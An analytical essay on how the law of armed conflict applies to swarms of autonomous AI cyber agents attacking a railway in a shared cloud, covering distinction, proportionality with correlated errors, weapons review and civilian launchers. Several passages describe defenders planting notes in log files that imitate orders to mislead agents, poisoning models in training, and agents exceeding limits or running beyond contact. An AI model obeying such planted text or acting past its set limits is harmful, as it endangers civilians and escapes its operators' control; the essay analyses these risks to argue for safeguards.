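Treating data as an object also gives an attacker more precise targets. State B's military timetable could then be a military objective in its own right, whereas on the narrower view only the servers and the building could be. Under Article 57(3), an attacker who can choose between objectives that offer a similar military advantage must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. As Biggio and Kastelic point out, this could oblige an attacker to target the data rather than the building.

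### What an agent may delete, encrypt or disable

The table takes three of the national positions that CCDCOE reproduces and applies them to a civilian company's system. It assumes that nobody is hurt and that only the last row involves physical damage.

| What the instance does | Israel | France | Costa Rica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enters the system and copies files | Not an attack | Not an attack | Not an attack |
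| Encrypts files, so that the system stops until staff restore it | Not an attack | Attack | Attack |
| Deletes an archive that no running service needs | Not an attack | Unclear | Probably an attack |
| Makes equipment burn out | Attack | Attack | Attack |

An attack on a civilian system is unlawful, so an officer bound by Costa Rica's position would have to stop her agents from encrypting the company's files. Under Israel's position, any limit would have to come from the more general duties that cover all military operations. Allies who run agents together will need one set of limits, and the strictest partner's limits are the safest choice.

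In the rail example, suppose State B's technicians have to reinstall the scheduling servers to get them working again. France would call the operation that disabled them an attack, but Israel would not. State A could defend the operation under either position if the servers were a military objective.

### Which machines are military objectives?

Article 52(2) of AP I sets a test with two parts, and an object must meet both:

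- By its nature, location, purpose or use, it makes an effective contribution to military action.
- Destroying, capturing or neutralising it, in the circumstances at the time, offers a definite military advantage.

Any object that is not a military objective is civilian. In the definition of a military objective, the important words for servers are "use", which refers to what the machine does now, and "purpose", which refers to what its owner intends to do with it.

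Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* describes the contribution requirement as a fairly low bar, though the contribution must be real. A server that runs an army's intelligence software meets the requirement, but one that holds the personnel records of the army's civilian park rangers does not. A cloud company's contract with the armed forces does not show that a particular machine meets the requirement, because the machine itself must be in military service.

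The advantage requirement depends more on the circumstances at the time of the attack. Just Security argues that striking one of several data centres with copies of the same military data still gives a definite advantage, though a smaller one. That seems too permissive where a standby system takes over at once. If State B's railway could switch to a duplicate within seconds, disabling the first set of servers would not delay any trains. Without such a duplicate, the servers pass both parts of the test, since they schedule trains carrying troops and ammunition, and disabling them would delay those trains that night.

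An attacker must know whether a target is military before attacking it. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a third centre, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterwards. Iranian state television said the aim was to identify the centres' role in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. Just Security replies that an attacker cannot use an attack to find out whether the target is lawful. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) considers the strikes likely war crimes. Just Security is more cautious because nobody has published evidence of whether any army used those centres. Its caution fits the known facts better.

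Unlike a drone, an agent can enter a server, read what is there and leave without doing harm. Germany and Costa Rica both say that intrusion and copying alone are not attacks. The duty to verify targets therefore requires more of State A's officer than of a drone commander who sees only a roof.

### One machine with several customers

A cloud company usually divides each physical machine into several virtual ones and rents them to different customers, known as tenants. The railway and the hospital could be tenants on the same machine. UNIDIR expects armed forces to depend more and more on commercial clouds, because only commercial providers can currently manage the scale of computing they need.

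States disagree about how to treat an object with both military and civilian uses. The United States and Israel hold that if one part of an indivisible object is a military objective, the whole object is, and an attacker need not count damage to the civilian parts. The ICRC holds that an attacker must count those parts when it weighs the expected harm and chooses its precautions. The disagreement matters a great deal for a missile strike on a data centre, where fire will probably destroy military and civilian servers together.

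It should make less difference to an agent, because software can often shut down the railway's virtual machine and leave the hospital's running. In that case, the physical machine is not indivisible. State A would struggle to justify an instance that turned off the whole machine when shutting down the railway's part would have stopped the trains just as well. The *Tallinn Manual* also forbids attackers to treat clearly separate military targets in mainly civilian infrastructure as one target if doing so would harm civilians or civilian objects.

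Some components cannot be divided this way, such as the software that manages all the tenants, the storage they share and the cables that connect them. The *Tallinn Manual* compares a network to a system of roads. If military messages might take any of several routes, each likely route may qualify as a military objective. The manual treats an attack on the whole internet as a purely theoretical possibility. Zhou adds that not every military use makes civilian infrastructure a military objective, which is consistent with the two-part test. A few soldiers' emails home over a national provider's cables would hardly make an effective contribution to military action.

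### Doubt and indiscriminate attacks

Article 52(3) of AP I requires an attacker in doubt to presume that an object that normally serves civilians is not helping military action. The US Defense Department's manual has a similar presumption. Neither text sets the acceptable level of doubt as a percentage. Just Security suggests that it depends on the value of the target, the chance of success and how much a mistake would harm civilians.

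Doubt about whether a target is military is a bigger problem in a shared cloud than an agent's accuracy might suggest. Suppose the cloud has 10,000 virtual servers, 20 of which schedule military trains. An agent correctly recognises 99 percent of the military servers and mistakes only 1 percent of the civilian ones for military. If it searches the entire cloud, it will pick out about 20 military servers and 100 civilian ones, so five of every six targets will be civilian. If State A first confines the agent to the railway's own account, which has 20 military and 20 civilian servers, it will make less than one mistake on average. In this example, narrowing the search protects civilians more than any likely improvement in the model would.

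An officer who ignored such figures might be launching an indiscriminate attack. Under Article 51(4), an attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, or uses a weapon that cannot be directed at one. An order to 2,000 instances to wipe whatever looks important in State B's cloud would fit that description, even if most of what they wiped was military.

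An attack is also indiscriminate if the attacker cannot limit the weapon's effects as AP I requires. An instance might identify the scheduling server correctly and still copy itself onto every machine it reaches, much as NotPetya spread far beyond Ukraine. Biggio and Kastelic give the example of data-wiping malware that spreads uncontrollably through a data centre. A state that requires physical damage for an attack and does not regard data as an object might not consider this an attack, and on that view the ban on indiscriminate attacks would not apply.

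As a precaution, engineers should build a firm cap on copying into the software that runs the model instead of relying on a written instruction.

### A target list, a profile or a goal

State A can give its agents a list of targets, a description of what to look for, or only a result to achieve. This choice largely determines who applies the two-part test and when.

If the agent works from a fixed list of targets, people examine each server beforehand and the agent decides only how to reach it. This is closest to ordinary military practice, in which officers and lawyers approve a target before anyone fires. But the list can go out of date because cloud companies reassign network addresses, sometimes within hours. An address that belonged to a railway at noon might belong to a clinic by midnight. The agent should therefore confirm that the server is still the one on the list, and stop if it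 isn't.

A target profile describes a class of objects. People approve the description without seeing each object, and the agent attacks whatever matches. This is defensible if the features in the profile occur only on military objectives and someone has checked that they do.

Stuxnet is the best-known example of a narrow profile. It first checked for the Siemens software. According to the security company Symantec, one of its two attack routines then acted only if it found a particular type of controller connected to at least 33 motor drives from a Finnish or an Iranian manufacturer, and only if those drives were running at the very high frequencies that centrifuges need.

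Stuxnet's target profile limited the damage it did but not how far it spread. It travelled through removable drives and local networks, and by late September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 40 percent of them outside Iran. Infecting those computers would probably not have been an attack under Israel's or France's position, because it neither damaged nor disabled them, but their owners still had to find and remove Stuxnet.

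Some lawyers think Stuxnet would have satisfied the rules on distinction and proportionality. That judgement is hypothetical, because there was no recognised armed conflict between Iran and the states that most analysts hold responsible, and experts disagree about whether the damage could have started one. In a war, a court would have had to decide whether an enrichment plant under international inspection made an effective contribution to military action.

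The case also does not generalize well to ordinary networks. Hardly any civilian site had that combination of equipment, but a server that schedules ammunition trains may run the same software as one that schedules school buses. A profile that identifies the military server would need facts that are harder to observe, such as whose orders the server processes.

With an open goal, such as "stop State B's army from moving by rail", the agent selects the targets itself. It might choose the scheduling servers, or it might find that the easiest way to stop the trains is to disable a civilian power company or the payroll of the firm that employs the drivers. To choose lawfully, it would have to judge each target's contribution to military action and the military advantage of disabling it. Current models can probably give sensible answers about both. But the AI Security Institute's tests measured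 whether models could break into networks, so the results are little evidence of how reliably models would leave civilian systems alone.

State A could combine these designs by letting the agents find their own way through the network but allowing them to disable only what is on the list. This would keep most of the flexibility that makes agents useful, since finding the route is usually the difficult part of an intrusion. The agents would still need limits on what they did along the way, because an instance that overloaded the hospital's server while using it to reach another system could do as much harm as one that attacked it deliberately.

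### Must a person make the judgement?

The precautions in Article 57 of AP I apply to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which means people. Some lawyers conclude that a person must assess each target, because applying a phrase such as "definite military advantage" requires understanding the war as a whole. Others reply that AP I does not require a person to approve every target. In their view, an officer may let a machine select targets if she has good reason to expect lawful results and takes responsibility for her decision.

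Participants in the workshop that the Lieber Institute describes took a position between these. They accepted that in a very fast operation it may sometimes be reasonable to rely on an AI system's output without checking it further. They also warned that people come to trust such outputs out of habit, and that commanders often can't learn from existing tests how reliable a system is. The argument from speed is weak for State A, which chose the date of its operation and had time to prepare, but stronger for the operator of a defensive agent that has to react to an intrusion already under way.

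Requiring approval for every target can leave officers too little time to judge each one. If each of the 2,000 instances proposed five targets during an eight-hour night, one officer would have less than three seconds per decision, so she would be signing for judgements she had not made. A dozen officers would have about 35 seconds per decision, which is still very little time to decide whether a server belongs to an army.

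The better reading of Additional Protocol I is that a person must decide what an attack is directed at, on evidence that justifies the decision, but need not approve every step. A list of approved targets satisfies this requirement, and so does a target profile that people have tested against real civilian systems. Releasing an agent into a shared cloud with an open-ended goal probably does not, because nobody has identified a specific objective before the release. The same release would be easier to defend inside an enemy military network with no civilian users, where even a badly chosen target would be military. Holding someone accountable afterwards does not replace the decision about what to attack, because the duty to verify targets applies before the attack.

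### Decoys, planted instructions and lost contact

State B will try to mislead the agents, and some of its deceptions will be lawful. Article 37(2) of AP I permits ruses of war, including decoys and misinformation. State B could set up a false scheduling server full of invented timetables and let State A's instances spend the night on it. It could not lawfully make the hospital's real server look like the railway's to draw the attack there, because it must protect its own medical services. It also may not disguise the railway's server as part of the hospital to shield that server from attack.

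Such deception makes it less useful for an instance to look inside State B's servers before attacking, because State B could have written anything the instance reads there. A language model is especially vulnerable because it receives both its orders and its evidence as text. State B could plant a note in a log file that identifies the hospital's database as the army's backup, or one that imitates a new order from State A's command. If the note deceives one instance, it will probably deceive many others running the same model.

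According to the Lieber Institute's account, small amounts of malicious data can corrupt a language model during training, and the sabotage may go unnoticed for a long time. An officer could then release agents that passed every test but still misidentify one particular kind of server. The workshop's participants also warned that if State A poisoned an AI system that State B used for targeting, State A would find it hard to foresee what the system would do and whom it would affect.

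State A should therefore base its target list partly on evidence that State B's network administrators cannot alter, such as intercepted train orders or reports from a source in the railway. Before releasing the agents, it should test them against false labels and planted notes, since any competent defender would use both. If an instance finds evidence on the server that contradicts the list, it should treat the server's status as in doubt, leave the server alone and report back.

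An instance may be unable to report back if the scheduling servers are on a network with no outside connection, or if State B notices the intrusion and cuts the link. An officer who has lost contact can't call off the attack if she learns that the target is civilian, so each instance needs a time limit and must be able to stop by itself. Commanders may resist a rule that agents stop whenever they lose contact, because State B could then defeat the whole release by unplugging a cable. They could point out that nobody can recall an artillery shell either, but a shell lands within minutes, while an instance may keep working for days after the railway has moved out and another customer has taken over the servers.

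## How is proportionality judged when thousands of agents act at once?

Suppose State A's target list is accurate, and all 2,000 instances attack only servers that schedule military trains. The attack could still be unlawful, because those servers share machines, storage and cables with a hospital. The rule of proportionality limits the civilian harm State A may expect to cause when it attacks a lawful target. Its drafters were thinking of shells and bombs. To apply it to a mass release of software, State A's lawyers have to decide which instances to judge together and how to treat an error that every copy of a model might make at once.

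### What the rule requires

Under Articles 51(5)(b) and 57 of AP I, the incidental harm an attacker expects must not be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Harm is incidental when it is a side effect of attacking a lawful target.

Proportionality depends on what the attacker could have known before the attack. In *Galić* (2003), the Yugoslavia tribunal asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. An officer who had good reason to expect little civilian harm therefore does not break the rule if a freak accident causes more, while one who ignored an obvious danger breaks it even if no civilians are harmed.

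"Concrete and direct" excludes vague or distant benefits. According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary on AP I, the advantage should be substantial and relatively close. Delaying ammunition trains the night before an offensive would qualify, but making State B's population lose faith in its railways would not.

No treaty specifies how much harm is excessive. Many military lawyers think that even extensive harm can be lawful if the advantage is great enough, whereas the 1987 commentary says that incidental losses should never be extensive. Even harm that is not excessive can be lawful only if the attacker also took all feasible precautions to avoid or minimise it, as the report of an ICRC expert meeting explains. State A could therefore break the law by causing modest harm that it could easily have prevented.

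### Which harm counts

In its July 2026 working paper, the ICRC says an attacker must assess all reasonably foreseeable effects on civilians, direct and indirect, including harm to people who rely on the infrastructure for essential services. In the rail example, the loss of the hospital's records is a direct effect. Indirect effects might include a patient's death on the way to a more distant hospital, or a fuel shortage in a town that the same railway supplies.

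The chain of effects ends where a reasonable officer could no longer foresee the next step, which depends partly on what she knows. Agents that map a network before they act can show her far more of what depends on it than an aerial photograph could, so she may have to consider more effects. If she relies on an AI system for the forecast, she also needs grounds to trust it. A panel described in the Lieber Institute's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025) concluded that states must be confident that such a system's information is accurate and must protect its training data from tampering.

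AP I lists death, injury and damage to civilian objects as the harms to weigh. Whether a disabled system or a deleted file counts as damage is disputed, for much the same reasons that states disagree about what counts as an attack. Biggio and Kastelic find that these differences matter most for proportionality and precautions when an operation causes no physical damage. A state with the narrowest views might accept that burning out a railway server is an attack, yet give no weight to the thousands of civilian files the same operation wipes unless it expects their loss to injure people.

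Mere inconvenience usually falls outside the proportionality rule. The *Tallinn Manual* excludes it, along with irritation, stress and fear. The US Defense Department's manual also leaves it out of the proportionality assessment, but says separately that cyber operations should not inconvenience civilians unnecessarily. Gary Brown and Michael Schmitt, two specialists in cyber law, regard that statement as American policy. Peter Margulies disagrees in a chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga's collection. If a feasible technical step would halve the inconvenience caused by an operation without reducing the benefit, Margulies would call the avoidable half excessive.

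Brown and Schmitt describe the present law more accurately, since Article 57's duty to minimise harm lists the same three kinds of harm as the proportionality rule. But when thousands of instances act at once, an officer should add up the small disruptions before dismissing them. One instance that slows a pharmacy's computer for ten minutes causes inconvenience, but if 2,000 instances do this across one city, some patients may not get their insulin in time.

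### One instance, one target or the whole release?

AP I applies the proportionality rule to "an attack" without defining where one attack ends and the next begins. *Reflections on "Incidental Harm"* (2018) reports agreement that the unit is neither a single strike nor an entire military campaign, which leaves a wide range in between. When they ratified AP I, several states declared that they would measure the advantage from the attack "considered as a whole" rather than from isolated parts of it. An article in JUSTICE, a journal of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, quotes the observation that attacking states generally prefer to judge a campaign as a whole rather than the damage from each attack.

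Judging each instance separately can hide harm. Suppose each of the 2,000 instances has a 0.5 percent chance of disrupting the hospital, and the officer weighs that risk against the advantage of stopping the trains. Each instance seems acceptable, but she has counted the advantage of a single stoppage 2,000 times.

A related mistake is to assume that more instances always bring more advantage. Suppose each instance also has a 1 percent chance of disabling the scheduling servers, and that the instances succeed or fail independently:

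| Instances released | Chance that at least one disables the servers | Expected disruptions of the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 86.6% | 1 |
| 500 | 99.3% | 2.5 |
| 2,000 | More than 99.9999% | 10 |

The last 1,500 instances raise the chance of success by less than one percentage point and add 7.5 expected disruptions. Even if the release as a whole passed the proportionality test, State A would find it hard to justify releasing more than 500. Article 57 requires an attacker to choose feasible means that minimise incidental harm, and the number of instances is part of that choice.

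Combining too much creates the opposite problem. State A's planners might add a second target, an army payroll server that they can disable only by shutting down storage the hospital depends on. This attack would bring little advantage and cause serious harm, so it would fail the test if judged alone. If the planners treat it as part of the rail operation, the same harm may look acceptable beside the much larger advantage of stopping the trains.

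A sensible way to prevent this is to ask whether State A could leave out one part of the operation and keep the advantage of the rest. If it could, that part needs its own assessment. The payroll server therefore needs a separate assessment, but the instances working together against the scheduling servers belong in one assessment because they pursue one result under one decision. State A must use the same unit to measure harm and advantage. The states' declarations mention only the advantage, but it would make no sense to weigh the advantage of the whole release against the harm from one instance.

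Repeated releases raise the question of whether attacks should also be judged by their cumulative effect. In *Kupreškić* (2000), the Yugoslavia tribunal suggested that a series of attacks, each of doubtful legality, might be unlawful because of their cumulative effect. Later that year, a committee advising the tribunal's prosecutor on NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia reasoned more narrowly that a series of lawful attacks does not become a crime simply because there are many of them. The two statements are compatible, since the tribunal was discussing doubtful cases and the committee lawful ones. If State A repeats its release every night, the officer must at least start each new assessment from the hospital's current condition, because a hospital that has already lost its backup system will suffer more from the next disruption.

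Likewise, the harm that the volunteers' copies cause is not incidental to State A's attack merely because it happens on the same night. But if the officer knows that the copies are overloading the hospital's network, she should expect her own instances to do more damage there than they would otherwise.

### Ten expected disruptions, two different risks

In the full release, each of 2,000 instances has a 0.5 percent chance of disrupting the hospital, so the expected number of disruptions is 2,000 × 0.005 = 10. If the instances' errors are independent, the chance that none occurs is 0.995^2000, or about 0.004 percent, so the chance of at least one disruption is about 99.996 percent.

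Now suppose that the instances share a single fault. There is a 0.5 percent chance that conditions in State B's cloud will trigger it, in which case all 2,000 instances go wrong. Otherwise none does. The average is still 10, but almost everything else changes:

| | Independent errors | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected disruptions | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of no disruption | 0.004% | 99.5% |
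| Chance of at least one | 99.996% | 0.5% |
| Number of disruptions if things go wrong | Usually 4 to 16 | 2,000 |

Whether independent errors or a shared fault is worse depends on whom the errors affect. If there is only one hospital, independent errors are much worse for its patients, because they make a disruption almost certain, while the shared fault has only a 1 in 200 chance of causing one. If each instance works near a different clinic, independent errors would disrupt about ten clinics, whose patients could probably go elsewhere. The shared fault would have the same 1 in 200 chance of occurring, but it would disable all 2,000 clinics at once, and their patients would have nowhere else to go.

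Real releases will fall between these extremes. Instances of one model meet different machines, but they share the same training, instructions and blind spots. If *N* instances each err with probability *p*, and the errors of any two have correlation *ρ*, the standard deviation of the number of errors (roughly, how far it tends to fall from the average) is the square root of *Np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*). In this example, the standard deviation is 3.2 with no correlation, 14.5 with a correlation of just 0.01, and 141 with complete correlation. An officer who treats the instances as independent when their errors are even slightly correlated will badly underestimate the chance of a night with far more errors than expected.

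The law has no specific rule for correlated errors, or even a settled way to treat probability. Most of the *Tallinn Manual*'s experts thought that an attacker who reasonably expects some harm must count it in full, while one who regards it as speculative may ignore it. A few would have given less weight to less probable harm. Neither approach works well here. The majority's approach would make the officer treat the 1 in 200 risk either as nothing or as 2,000 certain disruptions. Multiplying harm by its probability gives 10 in both columns of the table, which hides the difference between them.

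That leaves the standard of the reasonable commander. In the independent case, harm to the hospital is almost certain, and the officer has to weigh it on any view. In the shared case, a reasonable commander who knew of the fault would want to know the worst plausible outcome as well as the average, and would usually delay the release until engineers had fixed the fault. If the commander did not know of the fault, a court would probably consider whether proper testing would have found it.

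Courts have given little guidance on this. *Hague Law* (2013) studies how international criminal trials have dealt with proportionality, and a later note points to a lack of new case law.

### Why a score cannot replace the judgement

Probabilities can describe the harm but cannot determine whether it is excessive, because military advantage and civilian suffering have no common unit. The committee that reviewed NATO's bombing thought it unlikely that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would assign them the same relative values.

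Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, nevertheless propose a numerical threshold for what they call meaningful human control. They score a system from 0 to 1 on five dimensions and take a weighted average:

- how well the deployer understands the system (25 percent)
- how well the deployer can predict its actions (25 percent)
- whether people can override it (30 percent)
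- how much time they have to intervene (10 percent)
- whether outsiders can audit it afterwards (10 percent)

The system must reach a threshold of 0.7*π* + 0.3(1 − 1/*R*), where *π* is the probability that the most civilian-looking target is civilian and *R* is the minimum acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm. With *R* at 15, the threshold is 0.875 when *π* is 0.85 and 0.98 when the target is certain to be civilian (*π* = 1).

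Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that no court has adopted a ratio of 15. Changing the number would not solve the problem, because AP I prohibits excessive harm and does not require the advantage to be a fixed multiple of the harm. It is also unclear why such a ratio should determine how good a stop button must be, since a commander with perfect control over her software could still use it to carry out a grossly disproportionate attack. The ratio also has little effect on the threshold, which rises only from 0.835 to 0.889 when the ratio increases from 5 to 50.

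The treatment of civilian targets is a more serious flaw. A system with full marks would score 1 and pass the 0.98 threshold even if its target were a hospital, though no amount of control makes such an attack lawful. The formula also omits the number of copies, so one instance and 2,000 instances of the same model get the same score, even though they pose very different risks.

Nayak and colleagues tested the score on eleven past operations, all of which failed, and on an imaginary, well-governed defensive system, which passed with 0.91. They then had three instances of a language model repeat the scoring. The instances agreed closely with one another and again failed all eleven operations, but they gave the imaginary system only 0.80 to 0.82, below the threshold. Nayak and colleagues conclude that it remains uncertain whether any deployable system could pass. The close agreement is weaker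 support for the scoring method than it appears, because instances of one model are likely to share biases. The method also gives the lowest mark wherever public information is missing, so secret military programmes are likely to fail whatever controls they have.

The proposed legal use of the score is also troubling. The team's model treaty text would let a state escape responsibility by showing that its system had scored above the threshold and that the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed limits. States have no such defence under the existing rules, which make State A responsible for what its forces' instances do even when they exceed their limits. The five dimensions are more useful as questions that an officer should answer before a release.

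### Precautions before and during the release

Article 57 requires precautions that are feasible, meaning practicable in the circumstances. Margulies points out that what is feasible grows over time as technology becomes cheaper and more widespread. A test environment that only one army could afford ten years ago may now be within the means of many. For autonomous cyber operations, Margulies proposes four kinds of precaution:

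- **Reconnaissance.** The attacker maps the enemy's network in advance, by espionage if necessary.
- **Coordination.** Several different systems or sensors check one another's conclusions.
- **Repairs.** The attacker helps to undo unintended damage, for example by supplying a software patch.
- **Review.** The attacker studies past operations and corrects the causes of mistakes.

The case for coordination rests partly on the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which flight software pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to readings from a single sensor. The lesson for agents is that a second check helps only if it can fail differently from the first. A second instance of the same model, checking whether a server belongs to the railway, may repeat the first one's mistake. A different model would be better, and a check against intercepted train orders would be better still.

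Margulies concedes that repairs are the least realistic of the four in wartime. State B would hardly install a patch from State A, so Margulies suggests that a neutral organisation might pass it on. Margulies would also let a timely repair reduce the harm that counts against the attacker. That is reasonable for lost files that nobody needs until the next day, but the repair would not help a patient who needed an operation that night.

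Testing has to address both independent errors and shared faults. If errors are independent, about 600 test runs without a failure would show, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.5 percent. But even 60,000 runs in the same simulated network could all succeed if the agents shared a fault that only State B's cloud can trigger. To find shared faults, engineers should vary the cloud software, languages and network layouts, and include misleading records.

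Releasing the instances in stages is probably the best protection against the remaining faults. If the officer starts with 20 and watches the hospital's systems for an hour, a shared fault that is already active will disrupt them 20 times instead of 2,000, and she can stop there. Independent errors would cause only 0.1 expected disruptions at this stage. Staging slows State A's operation and may alert State B's defenders, and it will not catch a fault that appears only later in the night. But where surprise matters less than safety, releasing all the instances at once would be hard to justify.

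Limits on time and scope reduce how much the officer has to foresee. As with the cap on copying, software outside the model should enforce these limits, since an instance that has misinterpreted its task may also misinterpret an instruction to stop. The officer also needs a way to stop every instance, because a stop order that reaches 99 percent of them leaves 20 running. She must also be able to see what the instances are doing to the hospital, since otherwise she may not know when to stop them.

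Article 57 also requires an attacker to give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. A warning to the cloud company would reveal the operation, but State A could still warn all hospitals in State B weeks in advance to keep copies of essential records offline.

### How long an advance assessment lasts

Article 57(2)(b) requires the attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent while the attack is under way that the harm will be excessive. Eric Talbot Jensen, writing in the same collection as Margulies, takes this to mean that an autonomous system must be designed to stop in response to outside information or its own findings. He accepts that some conventional attacks, such as a missile launch, can't be called back. That exception should not excuse software that runs for hours because nobody built a way to stop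 it.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that an autonomous military system may operate where communications are unavailable, and may act faster than a commander can intervene. The officer must then assess proportionality before releasing the instances and rely on that assessment until they stop. The Lieber Institute's panel thought that commanders using AI must stay alert to unintended behaviour and determine in real time whether its use is still lawful. An officer with no connection to her instances can't do that, so she should give them less time and less freedom to act.

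No treaty specifies how long an advance assessment stays valid. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) simulated a one-hour planning session in which a person and an AI adviser weighed the benefit of suppressing an air defence network against outages on civilian fibre-optic lines. They could reach what the simulation classed as a lawful balance, but it was fragile when the environment was very uncertain. The result illustrates how quickly an assessment can become outdated, but it does not show what the law would allow, because the law sets no numerical threshold for fibre outages.

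The assessment should last only as long as the shortest-lived fact it depends on. If the last ammunition train leaves at 2 a.m., most of the military advantage ends then, and the instances should stop even if the hospital's situation has not changed. If the cloud company moves its customers between machines every hour, a forecast of harm to the hospital may be reliable for only an hour. A large accident that fills the hospital's emergency department would require a new assessment at once. The officer can list such events before the release and have the instances pause when one occurs.

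### Reviewing a model that keeps changing

Article 36 of AP I requires each party to determine, when it studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Alec Tattersall and Damian Copeland, in another chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga's collection, explain that the treaty does not define these terms and that each state decides what to review. When they wrote in 2021, only a few states, including Britain and Australia, had said publicly that their reviews covered cyber capabilities.

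Tattersall and Copeland find the duty to review weapons less clear for states outside AP I, but the United States conducts reviews as a matter of policy. According to the Lieber Institute, a Defense Department directive requires legal review of autonomous weapon systems when the department acquires or modifies them. Before formal development begins, three senior officials must also confirm that a system meets seven criteria on human judgement and reliability. Under the department's manual, not every cyber capability is a weapon, so some agents might not go through this process.

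A review can also set too low a standard. Margulies notes that a weapon passes Article 36 review if it has some lawful use. Nearly any agent would meet that standard. Approval would show that State A may use the model somewhere, such as on an isolated military network, but not that it may release 2,000 instances into a shared cloud. The reviewers should therefore state the conditions they examined, including the kind of network, the permitted actions and the maximum number of instances.

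An artillery shell stays the same in storage, but a supplier may update an approved model every few weeks, and a small change in training can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change. Jensen says that states need follow-up reviews for weapons that change, adapt or learn. Lawyers can't practically restart the review after every minor correction, but an army can't assume the old approval covers every update.

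State A could approve one exact version, lock it, and verify before each release that every instance runs that version. It would test each update on the cases from the original review and on new cases that target the changes. Engineers could clear an update that left the agent's behaviour within the approved range. The lawyers would review the agent again if it gained a new ability, was given a different kind of target or showed an unexplained change in error rates. They should also review any large increase in the number of instances, even with the same model, because Tattersall and Copeland understand a "method" of warfare as the tactics and procedures an army uses. Releasing 2,000 instances when the review assumed ten is arguably a new method.

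Nayak and colleagues propose that each review panel include an independent expert in AI governance and an IHL specialist, and that the state deposit its findings with the ICRC within 90 days after the system is ready for use. States would probably resist disclosing that much about secret capabilities. Appointing an independent expert with security clearance seems more achievable, and would at least make it harder for the unit that wants the weapon to approve it alone.

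### May a machine make the judgement?

Jensen argues that nothing in Article 57 requires a human to make the proportionality assessment. Its duties fall on the commanders who send an autonomous system into battle, among others, so people remain accountable even if software makes the assessment. Jensen judges an attack by whether it complies with the law, and argues that the law should be applied as well as possible, rather than only as well as a human could. Jensen cites Masahiro Kurosaki, who regards the "reasonable military commander" standard as a product of legal history that could be replaced by one suited to machines.

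The ICRC takes the opposite view, that AI systems must be designed and used so that combatants can make these judgements themselves. Computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, whom Jensen also quotes, objects on practical grounds that a system learning proportionality from examples would need precise labels showing which attacks were excessive. Such labels can hardly exist when the law leaves the question to judgement.

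Margulies takes a middle position. He writes that autonomous agents lack contextual judgement, can change their answers when their inputs change trivially, and are hard to explain, and that people tend to trust them too much. But human operators are too slow for some cyber operations, so Margulies would allow agents to act if the state takes the four precautions. In armed conflict, taking them would satisfy the duty of precautions, though Margulies does not claim that it would guarantee proportionality in every case.

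Both wrote in 2021, and current models handle context far better than the systems they had in mind. That strengthens Jensen's case, but there is still little evidence on whether models can judge proportionality. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tests language models on military law. One of its sample questions describes a target whose destruction would probably kill 15 civilians and bring a "significant" advantage. The correct answer only restates the proportionality rule. A model could answer every such question correctly and still be unable to say whether 15 deaths would be excessive in that case. Experts often disagree about such cases, so it would be hard to design a test that shows whether a model judges them well.

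Jensen is probably right that AP I does not expressly ban machine assessment. But the duty still falls on people, and an officer who lets software decide how much civilian harm is acceptable needs some basis for believing it will decide well. At present she could have that basis for estimates of harm, because engineers can compare them with actual outcomes, but hardly for the decision that a given amount of harm is worth the military advantage. She should therefore set the limit herself before releasing the agents. An instance may stop on its own if it expects more harm than she allowed, since the worst result is usually a missed target. It should not be able to raise the limit because it rates the trains as more important than she did.

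## Does a civilian who launches agents become a lawful target?

State B may attack the officer in State A's cyber command at any time, even while she sleeps, because she is a combatant. The volunteers are civilians, who lose their protection from attack under Article 51(3) of AP I only while they take "a direct part in hostilities". If launching a copy of the agent counts as direct participation, State B may shoot or bomb a volunteer while she participates, provided it follows the other rules on attacks. No treaty defines direct participation.

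### The ICRC's three criteria

The most widely used definition comes from guidance of 2009, the ICRC's *Direct Participation in Hostilities*. A civilian's act must meet three criteria at once:

- Threshold of harm: the act is likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to cause death, injury or destruction among people or objects that the law protects.
- Direct causation: the act causes that harm in one causal step, or is "an integral part of a concrete and coordinated tactical operation" that does.
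- Belligerent nexus: the purpose of the act is to support one party to the conflict by harming another.

The threshold is low for military harm, and interfering with an army's computer network can meet it without any physical damage. An operation that harms only civilians meets the threshold only if it is likely to cause death, injury or destruction. The guidance says that cutting off electricity or manipulating computer networks without any military effect does not qualify, even where IHL prohibits it.

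The direct causation test separates fighting from building up the capacity to fight. Someone who assembles a bomb in a workshop does not meet the test, but someone who plants it does. In a drone strike, the people who fly the aircraft, mark the target and relay the orders all take a direct part, although only a few of them cause harm by their own acts. A contribution need not be indispensable to count, so one of several lookouts at an ambush takes a direct part. A factory worker does not, even if the army can't do without the ammunition they make.

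Belligerent nexus depends on the observable purpose of the act, not on private motives. Rodenhäuser (2026), in *Civilian hackers in war*, gives the example of hackers who disrupt their own army's communications as a protest. They are not taking part in hostilities if they act for domestic political reasons and not to help the enemy.

The ICRC's guidance does not bind states. Schmitt (2010), in *The Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, recalls that the project was meant to produce consensus but became so contentious that many of the experts asked the ICRC to remove their names. The *Tallinn Manual*'s experts still generally agreed with the guidance's three criteria for direct participation.

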